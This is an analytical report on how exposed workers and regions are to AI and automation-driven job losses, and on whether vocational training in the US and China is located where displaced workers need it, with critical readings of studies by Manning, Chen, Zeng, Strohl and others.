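Losing a job does much more harm to some people than to others. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines generative AI exposure with an index of how easily people in each occupation could move to other work. The index is based on workers' savings, their age, the population density of the places where they live, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations expected to grow. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre) reports that the index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce.

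Some evidence supports each component. Savings, for example, let people wait for a suitable job. Age matters because employers are slower to rehire older workers. After the Great Recession, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost jobs were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of American employment, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million were in occupations that ranked in the bottom quarter for this capacity. About 86% of this group were women, and most did clerical and administrative work, including 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants.

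These workers make up the largest shares of employment in smaller places with many administrative jobs, such as the university towns of Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and the state capitals of Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada. They are not concentrated in San Jose or Seattle. Besides professors, universities employ people who process enrolments and answer phones, so a university town can be more exposed than it looks.

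The share of workers in the vulnerable group ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas. Most of these workers may be in big cities, even though small towns would rank higher by share. A town with 20,000 workers would have 1,380 in the vulnerable group at 6.9%, while a city with two million workers would have 48,000 even at 2.4%. The town may need help more urgently because it has fewer other employers, but the city would need far more training places.

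The index gives everyone in an occupation the same capacity score, whether they are a 30-year-old secretary with savings or a 60-year-old one with debts. A more serious problem for planning is that the index relies on evidence from relatively isolated job losses. If one firm in Springfield closes, its payroll clerks can apply to other firms, but there may be no payroll jobs to apply for if all the firms buy the same payroll software. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case the supply of jobs may matter more than workers' individual advantages, and the 26.5 million might then be less secure than they look.

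### Did high-risk places lose more jobs?

Researchers can check the forecasts for older technologies against what happened. The OECD compared regions' automation risk with their employment between 2011 and 2019. High-risk regions did not lose significantly more jobs or add jobs more slowly than other regions. Total employment fell in 42 regions. High-risk occupations lost more jobs than the rest in 11 of them and accounted for the entire decline in only six.

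This is not quite a fair test of the forecasts, because the scores reflect technology available at the end of 2021, some of which employers could not have bought in 2011. Large job losses can also be missed in a region's net figure. In 70% of the regions where high-risk employment fell, other occupations added more jobs than were lost. That helps the region, but a machine operator benefits only if they can get one of the new jobs.

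In a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues followed workers through employment records and measured each region's exposure by matching patents for digital technology to its industries. In 12 European countries, a region one standard deviation more exposed than average gained extra jobs between 2012 and 2017 equal to 0.4% of its working-age population. Most of the people who filled such jobs had not been working before, and many came straight from education.

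By contrast, routine manual jobs declined where the new technology was relevant to industries that relied on them, except in Germany. The entire decline came from people leaving employment, not moving to another region. Displaced workers are therefore likely to be near their old workplaces, which can help in deciding where to offer courses.

Barreto and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that American commuting zones more exposed to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 had lower employment and wages. In Germany, other researchers found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that growth in service jobs offset the loss. Much of the burden there fell on young people entering the labour market, who faced fewer openings, while many existing workers moved to new roles in the same firm.

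The Lexington closure shows that a town can lose many jobs even when its main occupations have little exposure to generative AI. The OECD lists slaughterers and meat packers among the occupations with no exposure, even in the near future, so a map of generative AI exposure would have made the town look fairly safe. 3,200 people lost their jobs there because of a shortage of cattle.

### What happened to young workers by 2026?

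Generative AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show up in national totals. Fortune (2026) reports that the OECD found no sign of widespread displacement at the industry level, and that in most economies vacancies grew faster in the most exposed industries than elsewhere over the year to April 2026. Most of the debate is now about AI's effect on people starting their careers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, at Stanford, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the exposed group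 therefore ended 19% lower than in the other group, which is the gap the researchers report. They found no comparable gap among older workers.

The employment gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

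Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the Stanford study, dispute that AI is responsible. Higher interest rates are another possible explanation, because they also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for interest rates and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

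Other results support the sceptics. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education an occupation requires, though that adjustment could remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which over-represent large firms. The Stanford team does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

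Researchers cited by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that year, so it cannot explain any decline that began earlier. By contrast, Barreto and colleagues cite research by Hampole and co-authors that linked AI adoption to higher productivity and growing employment in highly exposed occupations. Employment in these occupations could grow even while employers hire fewer beginners.

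The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It notes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. The first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but the report warns that companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons.

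AI is a plausible cause of the fall in hiring of young people in exposed American jobs, but nobody has yet convincingly separated its effect from that of other changes after 2022. For training policy, how the jobs disappear may matter as much as the cause. A 23-year-old whom nobody hires has not lost a job, so the official American count of displaced workers leaves them out. A programme that recruits recently laid-off workers would miss them too.

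### What can a planner infer from the maps?

A planner can use exposure scores to find out which local occupations a particular technology could change and how many people work in them. The planner has to choose the technology first, because a district with a car-parts factory and a large insurance office needs one list of vulnerable jobs for robots and another for language models, and a combined score would not separate the two. Planners in a state capital with thousands of office clerks can reasonably work out now which other local jobs the clerks could do and what they would have to learn. That preparation costs little and would still be useful if the clerks lost their jobs for some other reason.

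The scores do not justify a forecast such as "2,000 people will need retraining here by 2029", because they contain no date and no estimate of what employers will do with the time automation saves. Cash machines, for example, took over a bank teller's main task, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for years afterwards.

Even a correct forecast of which jobs will be lost may not show where the affected workers live. The OECD notes that highly exposed jobs are often ones that people can do remotely, so a company in San Francisco might cut the job of someone who lives three states away. Automation may also affect people who have not yet moved for work. If a graduate in Laramie would have moved to Denver for a first job in software but never gets the offer, the lost opening is in Denver but the graduate may need training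 in Wyoming.

Routine manual workers are easier to locate than exposed office workers and new graduates, because they tend to stay in the same area after losing their jobs. For the other two groups, the best guide will often be current local information on layoff notices, benefit claims, vacancies and the number of recent graduates without work. Layoff notices are an incomplete record, because many employers don't give written notice, and those that just stop recruiting don't have to. A budget that commits every training place years ahead based on an exposure map would have little left for towns with unexpected job losses.

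## Do China's vocational schools and teachers follow automation risk?

Chen and colleagues compared automation risk with the distribution of vocational schools and teachers across Chinese cities, and concluded that vocational education might not be where people need it most. This conclusion has some merit, but the shortfall they found is small and depends heavily on what counts as provision.

### American scores for Chinese jobs

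Chen and colleagues used the risk formula from the previous section with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so they first had to match Chinese occupations to American ones. Three paid students with a background in human geography each compared 413 Chinese occupations with a list of 702 American ones. A match counted if at least two students chose it, and the researchers settled the cases where no two agreed. A Chinese occupation with several American matches received the average of their probabilities. The researchers found no American match for leaders of political bodies and state-owned organisations, so they gave these occupations a probability of zero.

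The employment figures came from the 2010 census. Only 102 of China's 295 cities had published their results in enough detail, and the team digitised these from paper tables. These cities are not a random sample. Sixteen are in Henan, a populous farming province in central China, including four of the six cities with the highest automation risk.

A Chinese "city" in this study is a prefecture, an administrative area that includes the surrounding towns, villages and farmland. Nanyang, in Henan, for example, covers about 26,500 square kilometres, not much less than Belgium, and 79% of its workers were in farming and other primary industries.

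Chen and colleagues put the average risk at 79%. The simple average of the cities in their table is about 76%, and they do not explain the difference. Beijing had the lowest risk, at 64%, followed by Zhuhai and Shanghai. Nanyang's risk was near the highest, at 83%. Each figure is an average probability of automation, although the study sometimes describes it as the percentage of jobs at high risk. China had no statistics on the tasks within each occupation, so the team could not repeat the OECD's more cautious calculation. They warn that the true effect could be much weaker and advise policymakers to use the figures only to compare cities.

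### Two kinds of large city

In the United States, larger cities had lower automation risk on Frey and Osborne's scores. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between risk and size across their full sample of 102 Chinese cities. They suspected that the central government had created two kinds of city by giving some far more resources than others, and they tested this by dividing the sample in two different ways.

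The first division used the number of universities in two elite national programmes, 985 and 211, and the number of high-speed trains a day. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cities, produced 20 "premium" cities and 82 others. The second used administrative rank and produced 19 "elite" cities and 83 others. The elite cities are mainly provincial capitals and other high-ranking cities such as Shenzhen. Chen and colleagues call the premium or elite cities "advantaged".

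Whichever way the cities were divided, automation risk fell with city size among the advantaged cities and rose with city size among the rest. An example with four hypothetical cities shows how pooling the two groups can hide this pattern.

| | Small city | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 76% | 66% |
| Not advantaged | 72% | 82% |
| Average | 74% | 74% |

In China, size makes a difference of ten points in each group, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out in the bottom row. Chen and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, though statisticians usually keep that name for a stricter case, in which every group shows the same trend and the pooled data show the opposite one.

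The trends differ because the large cities in each group have different industries. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou have a lot of research, finance and services. Large non-premium cities tend to specialise in farming, mining or manufacturing. Among the non-premium cities, the number of people working in farming, production and construction grew faster than city size.

Chen and colleagues also found lower automation risk in cities where workers were spread more evenly among occupations. They compare this to the American results, but Frank and colleagues found that workers were spread less evenly in large cities, where risk was lower.

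The team had no access to historical planning documents, so they inferred the central government's role from where universities and railways were built. The train data are a poor guide to what shaped jobs in 2010. Guiyang, for example, is listed with 125 high-speed trains a day, but its first high-speed line opened in 2014. Some cities may also have got their trains because they already had a strong service economy.

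The premium group is also less clearly defined than it sounds, and in practice it consists of cities on busy railway lines. The table of cities marks 23 as premium, not 20, and they are exactly the cities with at least 143 high-speed trains a day. Putian, a shoemaking city with no elite university, is premium because it has 183 trains. Lanzhou has two elite universities but is not premium because it has only 112 trains.

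### What happened to teachers and schools

Chen and colleagues used a 2010 yearbook of city statistics to estimate how the numbers of vocational teachers and schools grew with city size. They measured size by the number of people in work, so they compared teachers per worker, not per resident.

| Group of cities | Vocational teachers | Vocational schools |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Faster than city size | Slower than city size |
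| Not premium | In proportion to city size | Slower than city size |
| Elite | Slower than city size | Slower than city size |
| Not elite | In proportion to city size | Slower than city size |

Large and small non-advantaged cities had about the same number of teachers per worker, but the large ones had fewer schools per worker. Since automation risk in this group rises with city size, Chen and colleagues argue that vocational provision should grow faster than city size. They want the central government to encourage or subsidise this.

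The table gives mixed evidence on whether the state gives its favoured cities more vocational teachers as well as more trains. Large premium cities had more teachers per worker than small ones (first row), but large elite cities had fewer than small elite cities (third row), even though many places, including Beijing and Shanghai, are in both the large premium and large elite groups.

Each advantaged group has only about 20 cities, so a few of them can change the exponent. The elite group includes small provincial capitals such as Lhasa and Haikou, which probably have colleges that serve a whole province. Those colleges would raise the number of teachers in the group's smaller cities and make teacher numbers appear to grow more slowly with city size. The result for the non-advantaged cities is more reliable because it was the same under both divisions and came from more than 80 cities each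 time.

### How much faster than city size?

The recommendation sounds demanding, but the figures imply a modest increase. Suppose automation risk rises from 71% to 83% as a city becomes ten times larger. These are roughly the figures for Sanya, a small tourist city on the southern island of Hainan, and Nanyang. The number of at-risk workers then grows by a factor of:

10 × 0.83 / 0.71 ≈ 11.7

The scaling exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 11.7, or about 1.07. If the number of teachers grows in proportion to the workforce, the two cities might look like this.

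| | Smaller city | Larger city |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Automation risk | 71% | 83% |
| At-risk workers | 142,000 | 1,660,000 |
| Vocational teachers | 200 | 2,000 |
| At-risk workers per teacher | 710 | 830 |

The larger city would need about 2,340 teachers, 17% more than it has, to match the smaller city's ratio. With an exponent of 1.15, it would have about 2,825, well above what the difference in risk can justify.

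Even 1.07 is probably too high for the group as a whole, because Sanya and Nanyang are near the two ends of the range and some small cities had a high risk, such as Liaoyuan in the north-east at 81%. The less risk rises with city size, the closer the exponent is to 1. With about 80 scattered cities, researchers would struggle to tell 1.07 from 1, so "in proportion to city size" may be as close to a match as the data could show.

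Chen and colleagues are therefore right about the direction of the gap between large and small non-advantaged cities, but the gap is a minor problem compared with how few teachers both have for their at-risk workers. In the invented example, both cities have more than 700 at-risk workers per teacher. If a tenth of those workers needed a new occupation in the same year, each teacher would have more than 70 to train, on top of existing students.

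### Bigger schools, mostly for teenagers

The slower growth in the number of schools may not mean fewer places, because Chinese vocational institutions vary widely in size. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mapped them by prefecture and county in *Influencing factors and spatial equilibrium of China's vocational education resources distribution*. In 2020 the average higher vocational college, which teaches above upper secondary level, took in about 3,250 students, while the average secondary vocational school took in about 650. A city could therefore replace five secondary schools with one college and still admit about as many students.

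If the number of schools scaled with city size with an exponent of 0.85, a city ten times larger would have about seven times as many schools. Even with the rise in risk from 71% to 83%, its schools would need to be only 65% bigger on average to offer as many places per at-risk worker as those in the smaller city.

A more serious objection is that most of these institutions are meant for young people. Zeng and colleagues found that prefectures with more residents, especially children under 15, had more secondary vocational schools. After adjusting for total population, income and industry, they estimated about four extra schools for every additional million children. That makes sense for schools that recruit at 15 or 16, but a prefecture with many middle-aged factory workers and few children would tend to have fewer schools.

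Chinese law requires vocational schools to train adults as well as teach full-time students. In the Ministry of Education's *职业院校全面开展职业培训 促进就业创业行动计划* (2019), a plan for getting vocational schools to train more adults, 14 government departments admitted that schools were not doing both jobs evenly, and that schools and teachers showed little initiative in training the public. A city could therefore have many vocational teachers, nearly all of them teaching teenagers.

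The figures on schools and teachers can also understate the training available to adults. China has 2,440 public technical schools and nearly 29,000 private training institutions, according to China Daily (2025). A yearbook count of vocational teachers probably misses most of the people who teach short courses at private institutions. If those institutions are concentrated in rich coastal cities, adult training could be distributed much more unequally than the teacher figures suggest.

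### Are Nanyang's farmers waiting to be retrained?

The case for sending more teachers to places like Nanyang also depends on the automation risk one assigns to farming. Frey and Osborne gave American crop labourers a 0.87 probability of automation, but farmers and ranchers, whom they classed with managers, less than 0.05. Someone who works a small family plot in Henan has something in common with both groups.

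Farming may account for almost all of the difference in automation risk between Nanyang and Guangzhou. As a rough calculation, if Nanyang's primary-industry workers, who make up 79% of the total, all had a 0.87 probability of automation, they would contribute 69 points to the city's risk of 83%. The other 21%, including shopkeepers, builders and officials, would contribute 14 or 15 points. Their average probability would then be about 0.70, which is close to the overall figure for Guangzhou, one of China's richest cities.

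Farm work disappears when machines arrive, but usually not through layoffs. A family hires someone with a combine harvester for a few days, and the son who would have helped with the harvest takes a job in a factory or on a building site, perhaps in another province. He may well benefit from training, but he needs it for his next job, possibly in the city he moves to. Chen and colleagues found that non-advantaged cities lost more population the farther they were from an elite city. Many of the people their formula counts as at risk in 2010 may therefore have left since.

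Vocational schools seem to pay little attention to farming. There were more schools where manufacturing and services produced more, but agricultural output had so little connection with the number of schools that Zeng and colleagues left it out of their final statistical model. They suggest that farming knowledge is hard to turn into a standard curriculum.

### Courses that follow local industry

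Neither study measured whether the courses would help someone change occupation. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used institutions' names to sort them into 18 fields and compared provinces. Guangdong had all 18 fields, and Tibet had the fewest. Textile colleges were most common in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, and secondary textile schools in Jiangsu and Guangdong, where textile firms also cluster.

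Zeng and colleagues regard this as a good match between training and industry, and it is for a school leaver who wants a job nearby. But a textile course helps a worker whose mill has installed automatic looms only if it teaches the new machines and the mill still needs people to run them. School names are also a rough guide to what schools teach, since a college with "textile" in its name may teach accounting and nursing too.

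### Where schools have closed and colleges have opened

The vocational system has changed a good deal since the 2010 figures. Between 2000 and 2020, the number of secondary vocational schools fell and the number of higher vocational colleges rose. Some secondary schools merged or became colleges, and others lost students as more families chose general schools and universities. China Policy's *disappearing secondary vocational schools* reports a net loss of 3,039 schools and 1.093 million students between 2013 and 2022.

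Several of the provinces that lost the most schools have cities with high automation risk scores. Zeng and colleagues counted 154 fewer secondary vocational schools in Heilongjiang, 142 fewer in Henan and 135 fewer in Anhui. Training seems to have shrunk in the places that Chen and colleagues worried about, but some schools merged, so it is hard to tell how much teaching was lost.

Four inland regions, mostly poorer than the coast, gained new colleges, so they haven't simply been neglected. Sichuan gained 19, Guizhou 17, Xinjiang 13 and Yunnan 11, while Shanghai lost seven. But China Daily's *Setting goals* reports that the vocational colleges with weaker ratings were mostly in central, northern and western provinces, including Henan. It also cites a report by a national vocational education association, which found that resources declined in steps from the eastern coast to the interior.

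Distance within a prefecture may be a bigger obstacle than distance between provinces. Zeng and colleagues used the Theil index, an inequality measure that can be split into parts, to compare gaps between prefectures with gaps between the counties inside each one. Gaps inside prefectures accounted for 85% of the inequality for higher vocational colleges and 52% for secondary schools. Colleges cluster in the main urban area, so a prefecture can have enough of them overall while a worker in an outlying county has none within commuting distance. Chen and colleagues could not detect this because they treated each prefecture as a single point.

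Zeng and colleagues did not include automation risk in their analysis, so they cannot tell whether provision follows it. Their results suggest that schools follow population, children and industry, and would follow risk only where it coincides with those factors.

### The subsidies of 2019

Since 2019 the government has put large sums into training adults. Much of that training takes place in companies, so counts of schools and teachers miss it. In May that year, the General Office of the State Council's *职业技能提升行动方案(2019—2021年)* (2019), a national plan for improving vocational skills, set a target of at least 50 million subsidised courses in three years. Local governments would pay for it partly with 100 billion yuan (about $14.5 billion) from surpluses in the unemployment insurance funds. That comes to 2,000 yuan per course, excluding money from other budgets. The target counts courses,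 so a worker who took three would count three times.

The plan made training free for groups including laid-off workers, workers whose employers were reassigning them, rural migrants and poor households. It also tried to change the incentives that kept vocational schools focused on teenagers. Schools could keep some of their training income for general running costs and count adult courses towards their teaching load. They were also to favour teachers of adult courses when dividing up pay.

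Workers could claim the subsidy where they were officially registered, where they lived, or where they worked or were looking for work. Someone registered in Nanyang who had lost a factory job in Shenzhen could retrain in either city. Because China has so many internal migrants, this flexibility may do more to bring training and displaced workers together than moving teachers would.

In the same year, the government told higher vocational colleges to admit an extra million students and invited laid-off workers, migrant workers and former soldiers to apply. There were 1,418 such colleges in 2018, according to Xinhua's *China has 11,700 vocational schools nationwide in 2018* (2019), so the expansion averaged about 700 more students per college.

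Automation risk was not a criterion for any of this money. The State Council's plan gave priority to very poor areas and to people who already had trouble finding work. It paid for courses in care, security, car repair and electrical work as well as AI and cloud computing. Poor areas often have high risk scores because they have many farmers, so some of the money probably reached high-risk areas anyway.

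Much of the subsidy goes to people who already have a job. Between 2021 and 2025, company employees took subsidised courses more than 42 million times and migrant workers more than 31 million times, according to China Daily. A course for an employee could improve their skills, teach safety or prepare them for a different post, and the totals do not separate these types of training.

### The campaign of 2025 to 2027

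The current national campaign aims to provide subsidised training to more than 30 million people by the end of 2027. It concentrates on high-tech industries and industries short of skilled workers, such as modern manufacturing, digital services and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft (Cheng, 2025, *New guideline aims to impart skills training to 30m people by 2027*). The government delivered 11.53 million subsidised courses in 2025 (China Services Info, *College grads seek skills boost*), and the labour minister promised training for more than 10 million people in 2026 (Xu, 2026, *China to train over 10 million workers, upgrade skills for new industries*). At that rate the government should reach its target.

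Unlike Chen and colleagues, who started from threatened jobs, this campaign starts from vacancies. This makes courses more likely to lead to work, but it also draws training towards places where firms are hiring. Local targets give a rough idea of the result. The last column shows each target divided by the number of years and by a recent population figure.

| Place | Subsidised training planned | Per 1,000 residents a year |
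|---|---|---|
| China | 30 million over 2025–27 | 7 |
| Shanghai | 650,000 | 26 |
| Guangdong | 1.5 million over 2025–27 | 4 |
| Ningxia | 20,000 in 2025 | 3 |

The local targets come from the Shanghai municipal government's *Shanghai unveils plan to train urgently needed skilled talent* (2026), the Guangdong Department of Human Resources and Social Security's draft *广东省“技能照亮前程 人才赋能产业”大规模职业技能提升培训行动方案（2025-2027年）*, and the Ningxia Department of Human Resources and Social Security's *关于做好2025年度政府补贴性职业技能培训工作的通知* (2025). Shanghai, which had one of the lowest automation risks in the 2010 data, plans several times as much training per resident as Ningxia, a small and much poorer region in the north-west. The calculation assumes Shanghai's figure covers one year. If it covered three, the rate would be about 9, still well above Guangdong's and Ningxia's.

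The comparison is limited because Shanghai counts courses, Ningxia counts people, and local governments may define subsidised training differently. Targets also don't show how much training took place. Guangdong's low figure is a reason not to assume that rich provinces always plan more training. But nothing in these targets suggests that places with higher automation risk get more of it.

Some provinces try to correct the imbalance within their borders. The Guangdong Department of Human Resources and Social Security's *关于做好2026年度省级专项资金项目储备和资金申报工作的通知*, a call for bids for provincial money, sets aside funds to build and equip technical schools in the east, west and north of the province and in its counties. These areas are poorer than the cities around Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

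Guizhou, in south-west China, sends many workers to other provinces. The provincial Department of Human Resources and Social Security says in its guidance for local training officials, *职业技能培训工作指引（试行）*, that courses should reflect the labour needs of the provinces that recruit these workers, as well as local trades such as embroidery and silverwork. A researcher who compared Guizhou's courses only with jobs in Guizhou would wrongly count some courses as mismatched.

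### Has anyone repeated the test?

No one appears to have used newer data to repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of vocational provision with automation risk across Chinese cities. China held another census in 2020, and by then it had closed thousands of vocational schools, expanded its colleges and begun its large training subsidies. Any of these changes could have widened or closed the gap that Chen and colleagues reported.

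Later research has tended to study workers instead of cities. SOAS's *How automation is reshaping social mobility in China* reports that the automation risk of a person's job now predicts their economic prospects better than their family background does. This finding strengthens the case for helping people in high-risk jobs, wherever they live, but does not show whether they have a training course nearby.

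New risk scores could change the map as much as new census data. Beijing and Shanghai looked safe in 2010 because they had many professionals, so scores for generative AI may reverse the pattern in China, as they did in America. Caixin Global's *Beware AI's Dumbbell Effect on Jobs* (2025), an opinion article, argues that AI is eroding mid-skill jobs in China while demand grows for high-skill and low-skill work, and that junior staff and graduates of middling universities suffer most. If that is right, Shanghai's large training budget may be better targeted than the 2010 map implies, particularly because the city gives priority to graduates and the registered unemployed.

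A new study could also divide the number of teachers by the number of at-risk workers in each city. This would show where the shortages are more directly than comparing how risk and teachers change with city size. Chen and colleagues already had most of the figures needed for this in 2010. For today's displaced workers, it would be better to replace the number of teachers with the number of places on courses open to adults, and to calculate the ratio for each county.

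## Do American colleges and training providers offer what local labour markets need?

Zeng and colleagues had to infer what Chinese vocational schools taught from the schools' names. American colleges report to the federal government which subjects they award certificates and degrees in, so researchers can compare courses with local jobs much more directly. Strohl and colleagues at Georgetown University did this for 565 commuting zones and found a poor match. In 283 of them, colleges and training schools would have to award at least half of their qualifications in different fields to match the mix of jobs expected up to 2031.

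This misalignment share was below 42% in the best-matched quarter of the zones and above 60% in the worst-matched quarter. The lowest share was 18%, in Americus, Georgia.

### How the Georgetown team matched courses to jobs

Strohl and colleagues studied certificates and two-year associate's degrees, the qualifications between high school and a bachelor's degree. Almost 4,800 providers offered them in 2020–21, including community colleges, private colleges and trade schools for subjects such as cosmetology. They pooled three years of awards, from 2019 to 2021, so that one unusual year would not distort a small college's results.

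They then used a federal list that links each subject to the occupations it prepares people for, and sorted the occupations into eight broad groups. Subjects with no clear occupation went into a ninth category. If a subject led to more than one group, they divided its graduates among those groups in proportion to expected local openings. Suppose 100 people finish a business course that could lead to management or office support, and office support is expected to have three times as many local openings. They would count 75 as trained for office support and 25 for management. This avoids counting anyone twice, but it makes the supply figures depend partly on expected demand, which may make courses look better matched than they are.

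To estimate demand, the team started with federal projections of job openings from 2021 to 2031. They divided these openings by state and education level, then among commuting zones by extending trends in where each group of workers lived between 2012 and 2021. This method can't predict a plant closure like the one in Lexington. The local data also end before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show how employers have responded to generative AI.

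### Would a perfect match help displaced workers?

The national figures show which courses colleges would have to expand.

| Group of occupations | Share of qualifications | Share of expected openings |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and office support | 4% | 27% |
| Blue-collar work | 12% | 23% |
| Food and personal services | 10% | 17% |
| Health care | 17% | 15% |
| Management and professional office work | 13% | 9% |
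| Education | 10% | 3% |
| Science, engineering and computing | 5% | 4% |
| Community services and arts | 2% | 2% |
| No specific occupation | 28% | 0% |

More than half of the total shortfall is in sales and office support, where the most common jobs are cashier, shop assistant, customer service representative, office clerk and secretary. Colleges award about 2 million of these qualifications a year, so closing this gap would mean preparing another 460,000 people a year for such jobs. Many of the jobs need little formal training. They are among the most exposed to automation, with cashiers scoring high on the older measures and office clerks on the newer ones. A college could therefore lower its misalignment share by training displaced workers for jobs they may soon lose to automation. Strohl and colleagues don't recommend a perfect match, partly because it could push people into jobs that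 are plentiful but badly paid.

Another large part of the mismatch comes from the 28% of qualifications that lead to no specific occupation. Most are in liberal arts, general studies and the humanities, and many of the students hope to earn a bachelor's degree. About 42% of graduates in these subjects transfer to a four-year college within six years. The misalignment share includes these transfer students' qualifications, even though they served their purpose. The mismatch is a real problem for the other 58% if they need a job, because their course didn't prepare them for a particular one.

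Some graduates also move away from where they studied. A year after finishing an associate's degree, 85% of those with jobs work in the state where they studied, and after ten years 78% do. The share who stay in the same commuting zone is probably lower, because a zone is usually much smaller than a state. As in Guizhou, courses that prepare people for jobs elsewhere can wrongly count as mismatched.

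The most serious omission for displaced workers may be courses that don't lead to a certificate or degree. Strohl and colleagues note that workers and employers pay for many such courses, often for retraining, but that they tend not to show up in data on qualifications. If a college ran a six-week welding course for laid-off packers, these figures might not include it.

### Why is the match worse in rural areas?

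The average misalignment share is 58% in very rural commuting zones, where at least three-quarters of people live in the countryside, and 46% in very urban ones. The very rural zones have an average of two providers, compared with 26 in the very urban zones. When Strohl and colleagues adjusted for the number of providers, the gap in misalignment shrank from 12 percentage points to five.

In Michigan, Detroit has 51 providers and a misalignment share of 44%, while a rural zone about 275 miles away (Charlevoix, Cheboygan and Emmet counties) has one provider, North Central Michigan College, and a share of 65%. But 57% of the rural college's qualifications are in subjects with no specific occupation, compared with 34% in Detroit. Recalculating the shares from the published figures without those subjects gives about 36% for Detroit and 48% for the rural zone. Much of the difference therefore reflects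 the college's role as the only local place to begin a general degree. The rest is a more practical problem for a displaced worker, because only 3% of the college's qualifications were for blue-collar work, which accounted for 29% of expected openings.

Several providers together can fit a local market better than any one of them does alone. If half of an area's openings are in construction and half are in health care, a college that teaches only construction has a misalignment share of 50%, and so does a college of the same size that teaches only health care. Their combined share is zero. In real zones with more than one provider, the misalignment share averaged 72% for individual institutions and 49% for the zones as a whole.

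Some of this improvement comes simply from adding colleges' awards together, because one college's surplus can cancel another's shortage. The combined score can't be worse than the size-weighted average of the separate scores, so the lower figure for whole zones isn't evidence that colleges plan their courses together. Strohl and colleagues have better evidence against the idea that competition makes each college more responsive to employers. They predict a misalignment share of 69% for an institution with no local rivals and 72% for one with 25.

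Among zones with several providers, the match was best where community colleges awarded about 40% of the qualifications and private institutions the rest. This is partly because for-profit schools award only 2% of their qualifications in subjects with no specific occupation, compared with 33% at public institutions. For-profit schools concentrate on health care and on food and personal services. A cosmetology school can improve a zone's score even if the jobs it trains people for pay much less than a laid-off machinist used to earn.

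Having many providers does not ensure a good match either. Los Angeles has 246 providers and a misalignment share of 53%, while Atlanta has 56 providers and a share of 31%. (Another of the study's tables puts Atlanta's share at 24.7%, and the study does not explain the difference.) The number of providers, their types and how rural a zone is together explain less than half of the variation between zones. Strohl and colleagues suspect that cooperation between colleges and employers explains some of the rest, but they had no data on it.

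### Places with no provider

Another 144 zones, not counted among the 565, have no provider of these qualifications within commuting distance by car. They make up a fifth of American commuting zones but contain 2% of working-age adults, because most are thinly populated rural areas. American Indian and Alaska Native adults are the most likely to live in one. More than 5% do, compared with 1.6% of white adults, but the difference disappears after adjusting for how rural each zone is.

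Others live near a college but can't easily reach it without a car. Strohl and colleagues cite research that found only 57% of public colleges offering mainly these qualifications were within walking distance of a public transport stop.

Other lists include a wider range of training organisations. *The Workforce Almanac Data Portal* (2025), from the Harvard Project on Workforce, covers more than 20,000 providers. According to The EvoLLLution, a higher education publication, 44% of US counties have no workforce training provider, while about 5% have more than 30. Many people can train in the next county, so the 44% figure overstates how many lack access to training. Maine has about 32 providers for every 100,000 people in its labour force. Nebraska, where Lexington is, has six or seven. Even if Nebraska's providers are larger, a big college in Omaha is too far away to be much use to someone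 in Lexington.

### Are there enough qualifications?

A college's mix of qualifications can match the mix of local jobs even when there is a severe shortage of trained people. The Community College Research Center (2026), at Columbia University, compared job adverts with community college qualifications in infrastructure, energy and agriculture, a group of fields that includes welding, lorry driving and equipment repair. In the commuting zone of Steamboat Springs, Colorado, these fields accounted for about 18% of the local college's qualifications between 2010 and 2023 and 18% of job adverts, but there were more than 17 adverts for every qualification.

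Across the country, the largest cities had some of the worst shortages in these fields, while some rural zones in the Great Plains, the South and the old industrial regions had at least as many qualifications as job adverts. This finding and the Georgetown result can both be right, though they seem opposed, because a city can teach a suitable mix of subjects but train too few people, while a small town can train plenty of welders and neglect everything else. The Columbia researchers also counted only community colleges, leaving out the private trade schools that improve cities' results in the Georgetown figures.

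Job adverts are an imperfect measure of the need for training. Employers placed almost 10 million adverts for heavy lorry drivers over the period, but an advert to replace a driver who quit doesn't create a need for a new course if the firm hires another experienced driver. A surplus of qualifications in rural areas may also mean that graduates leave for jobs elsewhere.

*Bridging the Middle-Skills Gap*, a 2025 report from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, covers 107 occupations in which more than half of young workers with a certificate, an associate's degree or similar education earn over $55,000 a year. It estimates an annual shortage of nearly 712,000 suitable qualifications until at least 2032. Of these, 360,800 are for blue-collar occupations, 253,000 for management and professional office work, 87,500 for science, engineering and computing, and 10,600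 for protective services.

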